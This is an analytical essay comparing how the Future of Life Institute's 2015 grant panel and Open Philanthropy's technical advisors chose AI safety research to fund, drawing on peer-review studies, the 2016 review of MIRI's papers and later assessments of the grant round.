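### What panels lose when close experts leave

Strict recusal can leave a panel without anyone who understands a proposal. In *'Are you siding with a personality or the grant proposal?'*, panel members at Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council repeatedly complained about this. One had heard of cases in which "every single expert in the country has to leave the room", even for minor conflicts. Others thought a proposal in a highly specialized field almost always did badly once the relevant expert had left. These are panelists' impressions,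 and some of those proposals may have been weak.

*When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) argues, from a practitioner's experience rather than data, that reviewers far from an applicant's field rely on surface signals such as prestige and how closely a proposal's wording matches the call for proposals. This would have been a particular danger for FLI, which was trying to detect old research in new wording. Such a reviewer might have seen only that the proposal used the right words.

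The economist Danielle Li measured both sides of this trade-off at the NIH. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013) analysed 93,558 applications from 36,785 researchers for the agency's main type of project grant. Committees reviewed the applications between 1992 and 2005 and funded about a quarter of them. Li also had full attendance lists for more than 2,000 committee meetings, so she could see who was present when each application was reviewed.

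Li counted a reviewer as "related" to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She measured an application's quality by how often other researchers later cited articles that the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review. The grant could have contributed little to articles published so soon. The measure also worked for rejected applications, because the NIH expected so much preliminary research that applicants often already had publishable results.

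But good researchers get more citations, so related applicants might do better because their work is better. To account for this, Li used the fact that permanent committee members, who serve for four years, have more influence than temporary members with similar qualifications. She compared applicants at the same meeting whose work had been cited by the same number of members. For instance, if two permanent members had cited one applicant and two temporary members had cited another, the applicants should be about equally good, but the first was related to more influential members.

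Her model shows how bias and expertise can pull in opposite directions. Let U be the value of the best other use of the money, so that a committee should fund a project only if its expected quality is above U. A related reviewer also gets a private benefit, B, when the project wins, and will recommend it if

expected quality > U − B.

If U is 60 and B is 5, the reviewer will also recommend projects with an expected quality between 55 and 60, which the committee should reject. But if a related reviewer can judge a project's quality to within 5 points, while a stranger may be wrong by 20, the committee may make better decisions overall by listening to the related reviewer despite the bias. If B gets too large, the committee does better to ignore the reviewer's advice.

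Li separated the two effects with a regression that, leaving out its control variables, looks like this:

D = a + bQ + cR + dRQ.

D is the funding decision, Q is the application's quality and R measures how closely the application is related to the reviewers. If related applications do better at every level of quality, c is positive, which indicates bias in their favor. If quality matters more to the decision for related applications, d is positive, which indicates expertise.

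Li found that reviewers favored applicants who worked in their own area, but also judged the quality of those applicants' work better. Each additional permanent member who worked in an applicant's area raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, or less than one percentage point at the average success rate. Improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation had the same effect. But the link between quality and funding was more than 50 percent stronger for applicants who worked in the same area as at least one permanent member. Li estimated that treating these applicants as if they were unrelated to the members would have lowered the quality of the research the NIH funded by 2 to 3 percent, measured by later publications and citations.

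The published version reached much the same result. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss at around 3 percent. Li (2017) wrote in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias, so keeping close experts has a small advantage.

Li's reviewers favored work near their own, while evaluators in the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues gave lower scores to proposals closer to their expertise. Those evaluators did not know who had written the proposals, but Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, found the same pattern when reviewers did know. They analysed 1,450 evaluations of 725 biomedical applications, using reviewers' own ratings of their expertise. A reviewer can be expert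 in a subject without having any stake in the applicant's success, so the studies may not contradict each other, but they leave unclear whether FLI's specialists would have scored proposals near their own work too generously or too harshly.

The NIH's conflict rules had presumably already excluded close collaborators, so the related reviewers in Li's study were mostly people who knew an applicant's work from reading it. Her result therefore doesn't show that co-authors should judge each other. For FLI, the closest parallel is a computer scientist who had cited Benja Fallenstein's papers. On Li's evidence, it was probably worth keeping that person on the panel, but her evidence doesn't extend to a colleague from Fallenstein's institute.

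The numbers may not apply well to FLI either. An NIH committee had 25 to 50 members, while FLI counted 16 reviewers in all, so one person's loyalties could matter more at FLI. Li judged quality by citations, whereas FLI cared about whether research would make future AI safer. If a 3 percent loss did apply to FLI's $6.7 million, it would be about $200,000, the size of many single grants in the round.

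Li's estimate also leaves out people who never apply. She told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority group or a rural institution might stay out of a field that looked "clubby". In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li makes a similar point about researchers who put less work into an application because they expect the reviewers to be against them. This problem was probably worse for FLI than for the NIH. Medical researchers depend on the NIH, but a machine learning professor could ignore AI safety altogether, and FLI had set up the competition partly to attract such people.

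A funder could still draw on some of the knowledge of a reviewer with a conflict of interest by having the reviewer answer technical questions in writing but take no part in the ranking. FLI's second round would have suited this arrangement because outside experts assessed the proposals before a panel ranked them. It is unknown whether FLI did this.

### The argument over anonymity

Li needed the reviewers' names to do her study. Applicants to the NIH usually know who most of a committee's permanent members are, but the agency protects candor by letting members vote anonymously and destroying the records of their individual scores after the meeting.

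FLI also kept its panel's membership secret. Secrecy is normal for the outside experts who write reports, but less so for the panel that produces the final ranking, at least by NIH standards.

FLI had better reasons than the NIH to keep its reviewers' names secret. If it had published a list of 16 people, only two of whom knew much about superintelligence, a rejected applicant could easily have guessed who wrote the most damaging comments. Those two people might need the applicant's help or approval the following year. Knowing this, they might have written blander reviews or refused to review. FLI was also asking busy professors to do a lot of work for a new and unfamiliar institute, and promising secrecy may have helped recruit them.

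But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking simple facts, such as whether a panel member had recently written a paper with a winner, worked in a winner's department or applied for a grant. Open Philanthropy saw the panel at work, but it was too closely involved in the round to be a neutral inspector.

Publishing the names would have made those checks possible, but it would not have shown whether the reviewers were biased. To test for bias, an outsider would also need the rejected proposals, as Li had, to compare applications of similar quality with and without a friend on the panel. Even a complete record of the 75 full proposals might be too small to reveal a modest bias. Li had more than 90,000 applications and was looking for an effect of less than one percentage point.

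FLI could have waited to publish reviewers' names until the end of August 2018, when the last multi-year grants were due to end. By then the list would have been much less likely to cause disputes, although any reviewers who had been promised permanent secrecy would have had to agree. FLI could also have published its conflict-of-interest rules, if it had any, and the number of times reviewers had withdrawn from judging a proposal, without naming anyone.

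## How Open Philanthropy's use of technical advisors differed

Open Philanthropy helped fund FLI's competition but chose its own AI safety grants differently. Its staff investigated one organization or researcher at a time, with help from a few technical advisors, whom it named publicly. To get a grant, an organization had to convince someone on the staff rather than outrank 75 others.

### From investigation to published rationale

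Each grant had an investigator, a staff member who studied the possible grantee. For example, Open Philanthropy named Daniel Dewey as the investigator for a later $100,000 grant to AI Impacts, which had also won an FLI grant. The investigator could consult the technical advisors and then wrote an internal recommendation, which senior decision-makers approved or refused. If they approved it, other staff rewrote it for the public, and the grantee read the result before publication.

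In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", Open Philanthropy said it kept the internal and public documents separate because it feared that staff who had to defend every grant in public would avoid those that were hard to explain, including some of the best. The public rationale is therefore a summary that someone other than the investigator wrote after the decision, and it may leave out part of what persuaded the investigator.

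Open Philanthropy could still be blunt in its published reasons. When it gave FLI $100,000 for general support in 2016, it wrote that FLI's planned campaign against investment in nuclear weapons was unlikely to lead to significant change. It also doubted that FLI's news service would improve press coverage.

Hits-based giving also explains why the technical advisors' role was only advisory. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail if success would do enough good. It expected the biggest successes to come from ideas that most people, including many experts, did not yet accept. It would have worried if no expert agreed with it, but it was prepared to choose among experts who disagreed. Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, wrote in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (2016) that Open Philanthropy's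 process deliberately put "major weight" on the views of individual leaders and program officers.

Open Philanthropy also preferred to choose people and give them freedom, and it assessed individual projects largely to learn how good the people were. FLI instead required each applicant to propose a particular project.

### The 2016 review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI is the best-documented use of its technical advisors. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Open Philanthropy's staff had talked with MIRI informally for years but found its work hard to judge, since the work was outside mainstream academia and did not always fit an established subfield. They considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Program officer Nick Beckstead led the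 investigation.

MIRI submitted five recent results: four written papers and one result not yet written up. Four of the five concerned "logical uncertainty", the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. An outside reviewer gave the example of a digit of pi too far along for anyone to compute. A sensible reasoner would give it about a one in ten chance of being 7, but under the usual theory of probability the chance is already 0 or 1. The remaining paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had both won FLI grants, dealt with how a program could check proofs about programs much like itself.

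Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each written paper. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Three papers got two outside reviews each, but Fallenstein and Kumar's got only one because a suitable reviewer was hard to find. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed the unpublished result because MIRI had asked for it to stay confidential.

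Open Philanthropy asked its advisors and the outside reviewers different questions. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, reprints the email in which Beckstead explained the plan. The outside reviewers were to assess whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new and hard to obtain, and whether they improved understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. The advisors were to assess how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more results like them would reduce the risk from AI.

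Under this division, the professors did not have to judge whether the work would matter for much more advanced AI, which was probably the question FLI's reviewers were least equipped to answer. Dewey spent about 100 hours on that question himself, in addition to the advisors' work.

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, to predict them. The table compares his predictions for the outside reviews with what the reviewers wrote.

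| Paper | Soares's chance of a "good" outside review | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar, on programs that check proofs about similar programs | 10% | An "important milestone", though not yet tried on a practical case |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | Two outside reviewers unimpressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | 8% | One could not confirm the proofs; the other thought it added very little |
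| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% | Very mixed, counting the advisors' reviews |

Soares correctly expected a cool reception for two of the papers, but he gave the paper that did best a low chance of success. That paper's reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. Soares had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the "Asymptotic Convergence" result incorrect. A reviewer found gaps in its proofs but suspected that they could be repaired. MIRI published clarifications, and Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax".

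Some of the criticism came from different ideas about the purpose of the research. One reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" pointed out that its method took doubly exponential time, which made it useless in practice. Soares answered that existing ideal methods of this kind could not be computed at all, so a computable method, however slow, was progress. He agreed that neither this paper nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was very compelling on its own. MIRI was interested in the difficulty of combining the two, which had led to the unpublished result on "logical induction". Reviewers who received one paper at a time could not easily see this.

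Open Philanthropy published nine reviews of three of the papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), five by outside reviewers and four by advisors. Two advisors rated Fallenstein and Kumar's paper differently, though both doubted that future AI systems would work mainly by proving theorems. One rated the work "less promising than usual" for AI safety research. The other thought it about as promising as other proposals, such as those sent to FLI. That advisor considered the paper's assumptions about future AI somewhat less plausible than those behind other work, but thought the case for its relevance was significantly stronger if they held, so the two considerations roughly cancelled out.

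### From the reviews to $500,000

After the reviews, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day to discuss the quality and relevance of MIRI's research. Overall, the reviewers and advisors had found the research technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper a notable exception. According to Open Philanthropy, the advisors thought an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce the combined output in one to three years. The advisors agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

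MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, bad reviews were weak evidence that it hadn't. Suppose the chance of real progress was 50 percent before the reviews. If reviewers would be unimpressed 80 percent of the time when there was progress and 90 percent when there was none, poor reviews would lower that chance only to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.9), or about 47 percent. If reviewers would be unimpressed by real progress only 40 percent of the time, the chance would fall to about 31 percent. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the reviews beyond the conversations it was already having, so it used the reviews but called its assessment uncertain.

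Open Philanthropy did not settle the disagreement among its advisors by a vote. Christiano had thought about the subject longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy wrote that he might have understood the problem more deeply than the others, and gave this as a reason to doubt its own negative view. Averaging the advisors' ratings would have given his opinion the same weight as everyone else's.

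Open Philanthropy decided against $1.5 million a year, but gave MIRI $500,000 for general support. It thought any amount from nothing to $1.5 million could be justified, and chose one that would signal substantial support without a full endorsement. It wanted to recognize MIRI's early work explaining the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI goals that match human values. It also thought a grant would bring more people and a wider range of ideas into the field. Part of the money was a "participation grant" to compensate senior MIRI staff for the considerable time they had spent on the review.

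MIRI (2016) announced this as its largest grant to date and said it would fund work on its two research agendas. The announcement gave no sign that Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about the older agenda. Open Philanthropy stated those reservations in the second paragraph of its own rationale, and added that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem.

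A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because of one very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher interested in safety. The balance of its advisors' opinions still left Open Philanthropy skeptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a much more robust case that the work might prove extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement. The review gave some support to Soares's claim that the earlier papers were leading somewhere. It also shows how much one trusted reader could influence decisions under this system, as Amodei's support for individual proposals had in FLI's first round.

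### FLI's panel and MIRI

FLI's panel had supported much the same research about a year before an outside reviewer for Open Philanthropy praised its first results. FLI's $250,000 grant to Fallenstein paid for work at MIRI, and Ramana Kumar's smaller grant was for a project that, according to Soares, followed on from his paper with Fallenstein.

FLI and Open Philanthropy judged different things, so their decisions do not show which process judged MIRI better. FLI's panel judged a plan for one project against other proposals competing for a limited sum. Open Philanthropy judged an organization, including its management and past influence, and gave money that MIRI could spend as it wished. The grant amounts also do not show how good each funder thought the research was. Open Philanthropy said that MIRI's research alone did not justify $500,000, and the size of FLI's grant presumably depended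 in part on what Fallenstein had asked for.

Open Philanthropy also had more evidence, with another year of work to read, some of which FLI's grant may have paid for. Amodei took part in both decisions, and Dewey, who had helped run FLI's round, helped decide on Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI. FLI has never published the panel's report on Fallenstein's proposal, so the panel might have shared the doubts of Open Philanthropy's advisors and funded the work anyway. A fair test would send the same proposals through both processes, as the Volkswagen Foundation did when it compared applicants' scores with its panel's choices.

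### Disclosure of ties

Open Philanthropy did not try to keep people with conflicts of interest out of its decisions. In the essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky wrote that he lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism and that some of them gave him the advice he valued most. He would have lost that advice if he had asked them to recuse themselves. He argued that if a few grants account for most of the good a funder does, losing even a few ideas from such people could greatly reduce that good.

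Open Philanthropy instead aimed to tell the people deciding on a grant about relevant ties. It also sought opposing arguments and the opinions of staff without such ties. It wanted its key staff to understand the most important issues themselves rather than rely on friends and advisors. Dewey, for example, spent 100 hours on MIRI's research.

On MIRI's grant page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that it had asked MIRI for work mainly by newer staff, partly because Christiano might have collaborated on older work. It said it wanted to minimize any confusion or conflicts of interest. This kept his own papers out of the review, but he remained one of the four advisors and was the only one to review the unpublished result.

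The tie was recent, as Soares's comments cite a 2015 paper by Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano. Fallenstein and Taylor also co-wrote papers under review. The NIH's three-year rule on past collaborators would probably have barred Christiano from reviewing those papers, and Open Philanthropy would then have lost the advisor who had thought about the subject longest. His relative optimism may have come from a deeper understanding, as Open Philanthropy suggested, or partly from having worked with Fallenstein and Taylor. Readers can consider the second possibility only because the collaboration is public.

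In August 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with organizations it funded, and edited the 2016 essay to match. It kept its rule about telling decision-makers, but outsiders could no longer count on learning about these relationships, and FLI had offered them even less information.

### The two models compared

The table compares FLI's 2015 panel with Open Philanthropy's usual practice for AI safety grants from 2015 to 2017.

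| | FLI's panel | Open Philanthropy's advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The panel ranks proposals, and FLI recommends the grants | Senior staff decide, based on an investigator's recommendation |
| Expertise | Experts from several fields, few of them likely to have specialized in advanced AI | A few advisors who know AI safety, with outside academics added for MIRI |
| Independence | Reviewers from outside FLI, whose ties to applicants are unknown | People close to the funder, and sometimes to the grantee |
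| Openness to unknown applicants | Anyone could apply | Strongly dependent on whom staff and advisors knew |
| Cost to applicants | A short summary for about 300, and up to 15 pages for about 75 | No competition to enter, but a close investigation could take much of a grantee's time |
| Public reasons | A list of winners with project summaries | A written rationale for a grant, often with reservations |

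The panel's great advantage was that it could reach researchers the funder did not know. Open Philanthropy had known MIRI for years before funding it. A professor of program verification who had never met anyone in AI safety would have had no such history, but she could apply through FLI's call. The call listed in advance what reviewers would look for, and she did not need to share the funder's outlook or belong to its social circle. A panel with members from several fields could also guard against the insularity that Karnofsky worried about, in which a funder hears mostly from people who already agree with it.

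A panel can also handle many more proposals. If a member of Open Philanthropy's staff had spent 100 hours on each of FLI's 75 finalists, that would have taken 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. FLI's 16 reviewers could have read the same proposals in a few weeks. Even a funder with excellent advisors would need a quick way to choose which applicants to study closely.

This breadth took up applicants' time. About 38 finalists received nothing, and all but those who withdrew early had written a full proposal. If each had spent two weeks on it, the total would have been about 76 weeks of research time. MIRI spent far more time on Open Philanthropy's review than each of these finalists spent on a proposal, but it received $500,000, partly as payment for the effort. An organization that failed such a review would have spent that time and received nothing, unless it too was given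 a grant for participating.

Advisors are most useful when a proposal is hard to understand without knowing the problem well. An advisor can ask the researchers what they meant, return to the question a year later, and notice that two unremarkable papers are connected. A senior decision-maker can then act on a minority opinion that might have been lost in a ranking. Someone also has to take public responsibility for the result. When the MIRI grant was criticized, readers knew that Beckstead had led the investigation and could see many of the reviews behind it, although they couldn't tell which advisor had written each one.

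The weight each argument deserves depends on how well a capable outsider can judge AI safety research. The MIRI review offers some evidence on both sides. The outside reviewers could say little about whether logical uncertainty mattered for AI, the question that most affected the grant. But one found gaps in a proof that MIRI had been confident about, and another recognized the strength of a paper that MIRI had expected to do badly.

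Experts in the subject could still disagree. Soares thought MIRI and the advisors disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to make very capable AI safe without understanding in principle how it reasons, and how far basic research could change the type of AI that people build first. More reviews of the same papers would not have resolved that. A funder has to take a position on such questions or spread its money among people who disagree, as FLI's panel did.

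The two models overlapped in 2015 because Amodei sat on FLI's panel. FLI's round used a public call and anonymous reviewers, but it also had a well-informed advisor who could speak up for particular proposals, so its results cannot be credited to peer review alone.

### Practice since 2017

Open Philanthropy later became less comfortable relying on one investigator for some of its grants. It struggled to decide how much to give organizations in the effective altruism community and to understand each one well enough to oversee it. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how the funder responded, by averaging the amounts preferred by a small group of people close to it. Open Philanthropy hoped this would make its judgments less idiosyncratic.

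With averaging, a single enthusiast can still raise the size of a grant. Suppose five members would give an organization nothing, $500,000, $500,000, $1 million and $3 million. The average is $1 million. If they voted on each increase in turn, a majority would stop at $500,000, and the member who wanted $3 million would have no more effect than one who wanted $600,000. In 2019, Open Philanthropy used the committee to give MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years.

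By 2025, Open Philanthropy was also taking unsolicited applications for AI work. Its *Request for proposals* on AI governance was open to anyone in any country, whether or not they worked at a university. It covered some technical subjects, such as tests of AI models and security standards for developers. Open Philanthropy ran separate calls for other AI work and may have reviewed proposals for technical safety research differently.

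Applicants on AI governance began with an expression of interest, which Open Philanthropy suggested they spend no more than an hour on. It aimed to reply within three weeks, while FLI had taken about a month. Like FLI, it did not plan to give most applicants feedback at this stage. Staff looked first at whether the project could plausibly reduce catastrophic risk and at the applicant's track record and judgment. They considered cost-effectiveness, risks and scale more fully in a later review. Open Philanthropy's criteria therefore covered safety and the harm a project might do, neither of which was among FLI's eight factors.

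The newer call was less suited to small projects. Open Philanthropy typically preferred to start with $200,000 to $2 million a year, and suggested that smaller projects try other funders first. Most of FLI's winners would have fallen below that range. But applicants could let Open Philanthropy share their materials with other donors, more than 20 of whom were interested in its recommendations, so one application might reach several funders.

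Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still gives individual judgment more weight than a vote. Its *Hits-Based Giving* explains that senior leaders formally approve grants but often defer to the specialists who know a field best. Investigators estimate a grant's chances of success and later check those forecasts against the results, a form of accountability that neither FLI nor Open Philanthropy described for its reviewers in 2015. This general account of grantmaking mentions no review panel, and it rejects requiring consensus because compromise tends to filter out unusual ideas.

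Experienced staff can also approve some grants at their own discretion. Coefficient Giving cites one that went from proposal to approval in three days, compared with more than five months for FLI's round.

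## What the later record says about the quality of selection

FLI kept the rejected proposals secret, so outsiders cannot judge its selection in the obvious way, by comparing what the winners and the rejected applicants went on to do. Open Philanthropy had read the rejected proposals, but its April 2017 assessment of the round covered only the winners, whose projects had by then been running for about a year and a half.

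### Open Philanthropy's assessment in 2017

Open Philanthropy sorted most of the 37 projects into groups, almost entirely without naming them.

| Group | Projects | Open Philanthropy's view |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the field | 4 | Particularly likely to help AI safety grow as a field |
| Other promising projects | 9 | It might have funded them itself, and they seemed unlikely to have happened without the round |
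| Policy and strategy | 6 | It probably would not have funded them, and some might well have happened anyway |
| Effective altruism community | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
| Rationality training | 2 | Likely to be valuable; it had since made its own grants to both recipients |

If no project belongs to two groups, the table covers 29 of the 37 projects, and Open Philanthropy gave no opinion on the other eight. If the groups overlap, it gave no opinion on more than eight. The projects left out are not necessarily the eight near the funding line, which Open Philanthropy assessed separately.

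The first two groups contain 13 projects, about a third of the total, which is a respectable share for a funder that expects many of its grants to fail. But Open Philanthropy was still mostly predicting which projects would turn out well, since the longest grants had more than a year to run. It also counted projects rather than dollars, and Nick Bostrom's policy center received 22 percent of the money. Given its subject, the center presumably belongs with the policy or effective altruism projects, the two groups for which Open Philanthropy saw the weakest case.

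The judgments came largely from Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the round before joining Open Philanthropy. He had relatively low confidence in them because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth, and Open Philanthropy called its look at the policy projects "brief". FLI's staff read the assessment before publication. Dewey and FLI both had some reason to want the round to look good, so the assessment is more credible for giving clear credit to well under half the projects.

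Open Philanthropy also listed some wider benefits. It thought Jacob Steinhardt's grant-supported workshop at a 2016 machine learning conference had helped build the field, though Steinhardt was one of its advisors. Stuart Russell had persuaded NSF to include language like FLI's in one of its calls for proposals. An NSF program director had contacted him partly because of FLI's open letter, but Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grant round had played any part. Of the two, only the workshop could be evidence that the panel chose well.

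### The projects near the funding line

About eight of the winners had been below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Open Philanthropy read their first-year reports and concluded that six projects had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

This is the only published evidence on how projects near the line turned out, and it is weak. The grantees wrote the reports themselves, and FLI used such reports to decide whether to renew multi-year grants, so they had an incentive to describe their progress generously. Open Philanthropy did not explain what it meant by "fairly well". The sample is also very small. Six successes in eight cases are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 97 percent.

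The larger gap is that Open Philanthropy gave no such count for the other 29 winners. The panel's ranking would look informative if 28 of those had gone well, but much less so if only 22 had, because the projects near the line would then have done about as well as those above it. Six good projects out of eight do at least suggest that worthwhile proposals remained when Musk's $6 million ran out. It is unknown whether any remained when Open Philanthropy's money ran out too.

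### How far a ranking depends on who reads it

Psychologists and medical researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested how much the choice of reviewers matters. The NIH keeps its reviews confidential, so they staged their own, which *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes. They collected 25 applications for cancer research. The NIH had funded 16 of these on first submission and the other nine only after the applicants revised them. The reviewers read the nine in their original, rejected form.

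The researchers replaced the applicants' names and recruited 42 scientists who had recently won similar NIH grants. They divided the scientists into four panels of 8 to 12. Each scientist wrote critiques of six applications and scored them from 1 (best) to 9, and each application that a panel considered had three assigned readers. The panels then met, discussed the stronger half of the applications for about 15 minutes each, and scored them again. Of the reviewers who answered a survey afterwards, 78 percent called the meeting very similar or identical to a real one.

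In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) analysed the reviewers' individual critiques and scores. They counted 43 reviewers and found no agreement among them about the quality of the applications. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

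In their 2017 talk *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier report the panels' agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Individual reviewers' scores had an alpha of 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. The researchers had expected discussion to bring the panels' scores closer together, but it moved them further apart. They attribute much of this to members commenting on one another's scores, for instance by telling a colleague that a score seemed too kind for the criticisms that went with it. In this way, each panel settled on its own idea of what a score meant.

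Open Philanthropy's representatives watched FLI's panel in June 2015 and thought it strong, but the Wisconsin experiment weakens that evidence. The representatives saw only one panel, and a group that reaches agreement after careful discussion looks convincing to observers. In the experiment, different groups each reached agreement just as carefully, but on different scores.

The finding of no agreement at all needs a caution, however. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, point out that every application in the experiment was good enough to win NIH money eventually. This matters because reliability depends on how much the applications really differ:

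reliability = real variation ÷ (real variation + noise).

As an invented example, the quality of all applications might have a variance of 4 and reviewers' errors a variance of 6, giving a reliability of 4 ÷ 10, or 0.40. Among only the best applications, the variance in quality might be 0.5. The same reviewers, making errors of the same size, would then have a reliability of 0.5 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.08.

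Erosheva and colleagues found this pattern in 72 biomedical applications with three reviewers each. Across all 72, the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method. When they kept only the top-scoring applications, the estimates dropped, in several cases to zero. Peer review as a whole therefore appears more reliable than the Wisconsin result suggests, but this is little help to an applicant near the funding line, who competes mainly with other good proposals.

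Other studies also find that reviewers are better at rejecting than at choosing. Gallo and colleagues found that pairs of reviewers of biomedical applications agreed about whether to fund 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the top-scoring ones, and more expert pairs did no better. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* cites a reanalysis of data on 130,000 NIH grants, in which review scores predicted later success only within the top 2 percent. Between 2 and 20 percent, they did little better than chance. In a field of 300 proposals, that range would cover about 7th to 60th place, and FLI's funding line fell at 37th. The comparison is loose because FLI ranked only its finalists and did not judge them by citations.

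Suppose a second, equally qualified panel had ranked the same 75 finalists and also chosen 37, and that scores follow a bell curve. By a rough calculation, about 25 of its choices would have matched the first panel's if the two panels' scores correlated at 0.55, the reliability estimated earlier for three readings. At a correlation of 0.3, about 22 would have matched. By chance alone, about 18 would have matched.

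The highest of these figures may be too optimistic, since FLI had already removed the weakest proposals in March. The lowest is probably too pessimistic, because FLI's finalists probably varied more in quality than 25 cancer applications that all won funding in the end. About half of the finalists won nothing, and they came from fields as different as program verification and weapons law. Still, other reviewers could have changed perhaps a third of the list of winners, and possibly more, most likely among the proposals near the funding cutoff.

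Most of the disagreement between reviewers in Hesselberg and colleagues' Norwegian data arose over particular applications. They attributed only about 3 percent of it to reviewers who consistently differed from their colleagues. So FLI could not have removed much of the luck from its selection by correcting for strict or generous scorers.

*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that the Wisconsin group proposed a modified lottery, in which reviewers would remove the weaker proposals and the funder would draw the winners at random from the rest. FLI could have done this for a dozen or so finalists around the funding line. The panel would have lost the chance to balance subjects or back an unusual project among those finalists, but FLI would have had funded and unfunded projects separated only by chance. Following up both groups could have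 begun to show what its money achieved.

### Papers, workshops and praise

FLI measured the round's results mainly by counting papers and events. Its *2016 Annual Report* (2017) credits grantees with 43 published, peer-reviewed papers and with 87 workshops that they "organized and/or participated in". Open Philanthropy repeated both numbers in its assessment as a rough indication of how many researchers had encountered ideas about AI safety. FLI's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) adds 33 academic papers and 118 conferences and workshops for 2017.

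The two paper counts add up to 76 if they do not overlap. But in July 2018 Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, said that the first round had supported "over 40 papers" (Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*). She may have been using the older figure, or the 2017 count may include papers that FLI had already counted or that had not passed peer review.

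The 37 projects produced 43 papers in little more than a year, but many of the winners were professors who would have published steadily without FLI's grants. The workshop total gives equal weight to events that grantees organized and events they only attended, and it may count an event twice if two grantees were there. The totals also favor computer scientists, who publish many short conference papers, over grantees like Heather Roff, whose work on weapons was meant to be useful to governments.

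Most importantly for judging the selection, FLI counted only the winners' papers. Danielle Li could test the NIH's choices because she also had publication records for rejected applicants. FLI knew who its rejected applicants were and could have searched for their papers too.

A speaker on FLI's own podcast also praised the round, saying that a research community had started that "wasn't there before". The speaker argued that the sum, though small compared with all spending on AI research, had made "an enormous impact" because the field had been so short of money and people. That may well be true, but it supports the decision to fund AI safety in 2015 more than it supports the way FLI chose the projects. In a field with almost no funding, many different lists of 37 competent projects would have made a large difference.

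### Safety in name only

FLI had a rule against recasting existing research to fit its call. By 2017, however, Open Philanthropy had become somewhat more concerned that applicants might do this instead of trying to find or solve open problems in controlling AI or making it reliable. It listed this concern among its lessons from the round. It did not say how many of the 37 projects were affected, if any, or whether it had seen the problem in funded projects or only in proposals. It also mentioned no grant that FLI had refused to renew for this reason.

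The public summaries are not enough to judge the quality of selection. Long Ouyang's summary on the Future of Life Institute's page about the round begins, "One goal of artificial intelligence is valid behavior", and validity was one of the topics in FLI's call. The rest of the summary is about improving tools that write programs from a user's examples. The opening could have come from someone repackaging a programming project or from someone who had thought hard about safety and decided that machines need to work out what people mean.

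One possible test is how much a proposal depended on its safety argument. Paul Christiano's project, which was about how a system could act as its operator would have wanted without constant supervision, depended on it entirely. André Platzer's work on proofs for cars and aircraft hardly depended on it. But this only shows that Platzer's research has other uses, and his proofs may still make machines safer.

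Open Philanthropy had a related doubt about the eight projects from the effective altruism community, which was that they might have found the money elsewhere. The people running them were already working on AI safety, so nobody suspected them of relabeling other research as AI safety. A panel that favored newcomers to avoid funding projects that didn't need the money would have been more likely to fund relabeled work, because newcomers have other research to continue.

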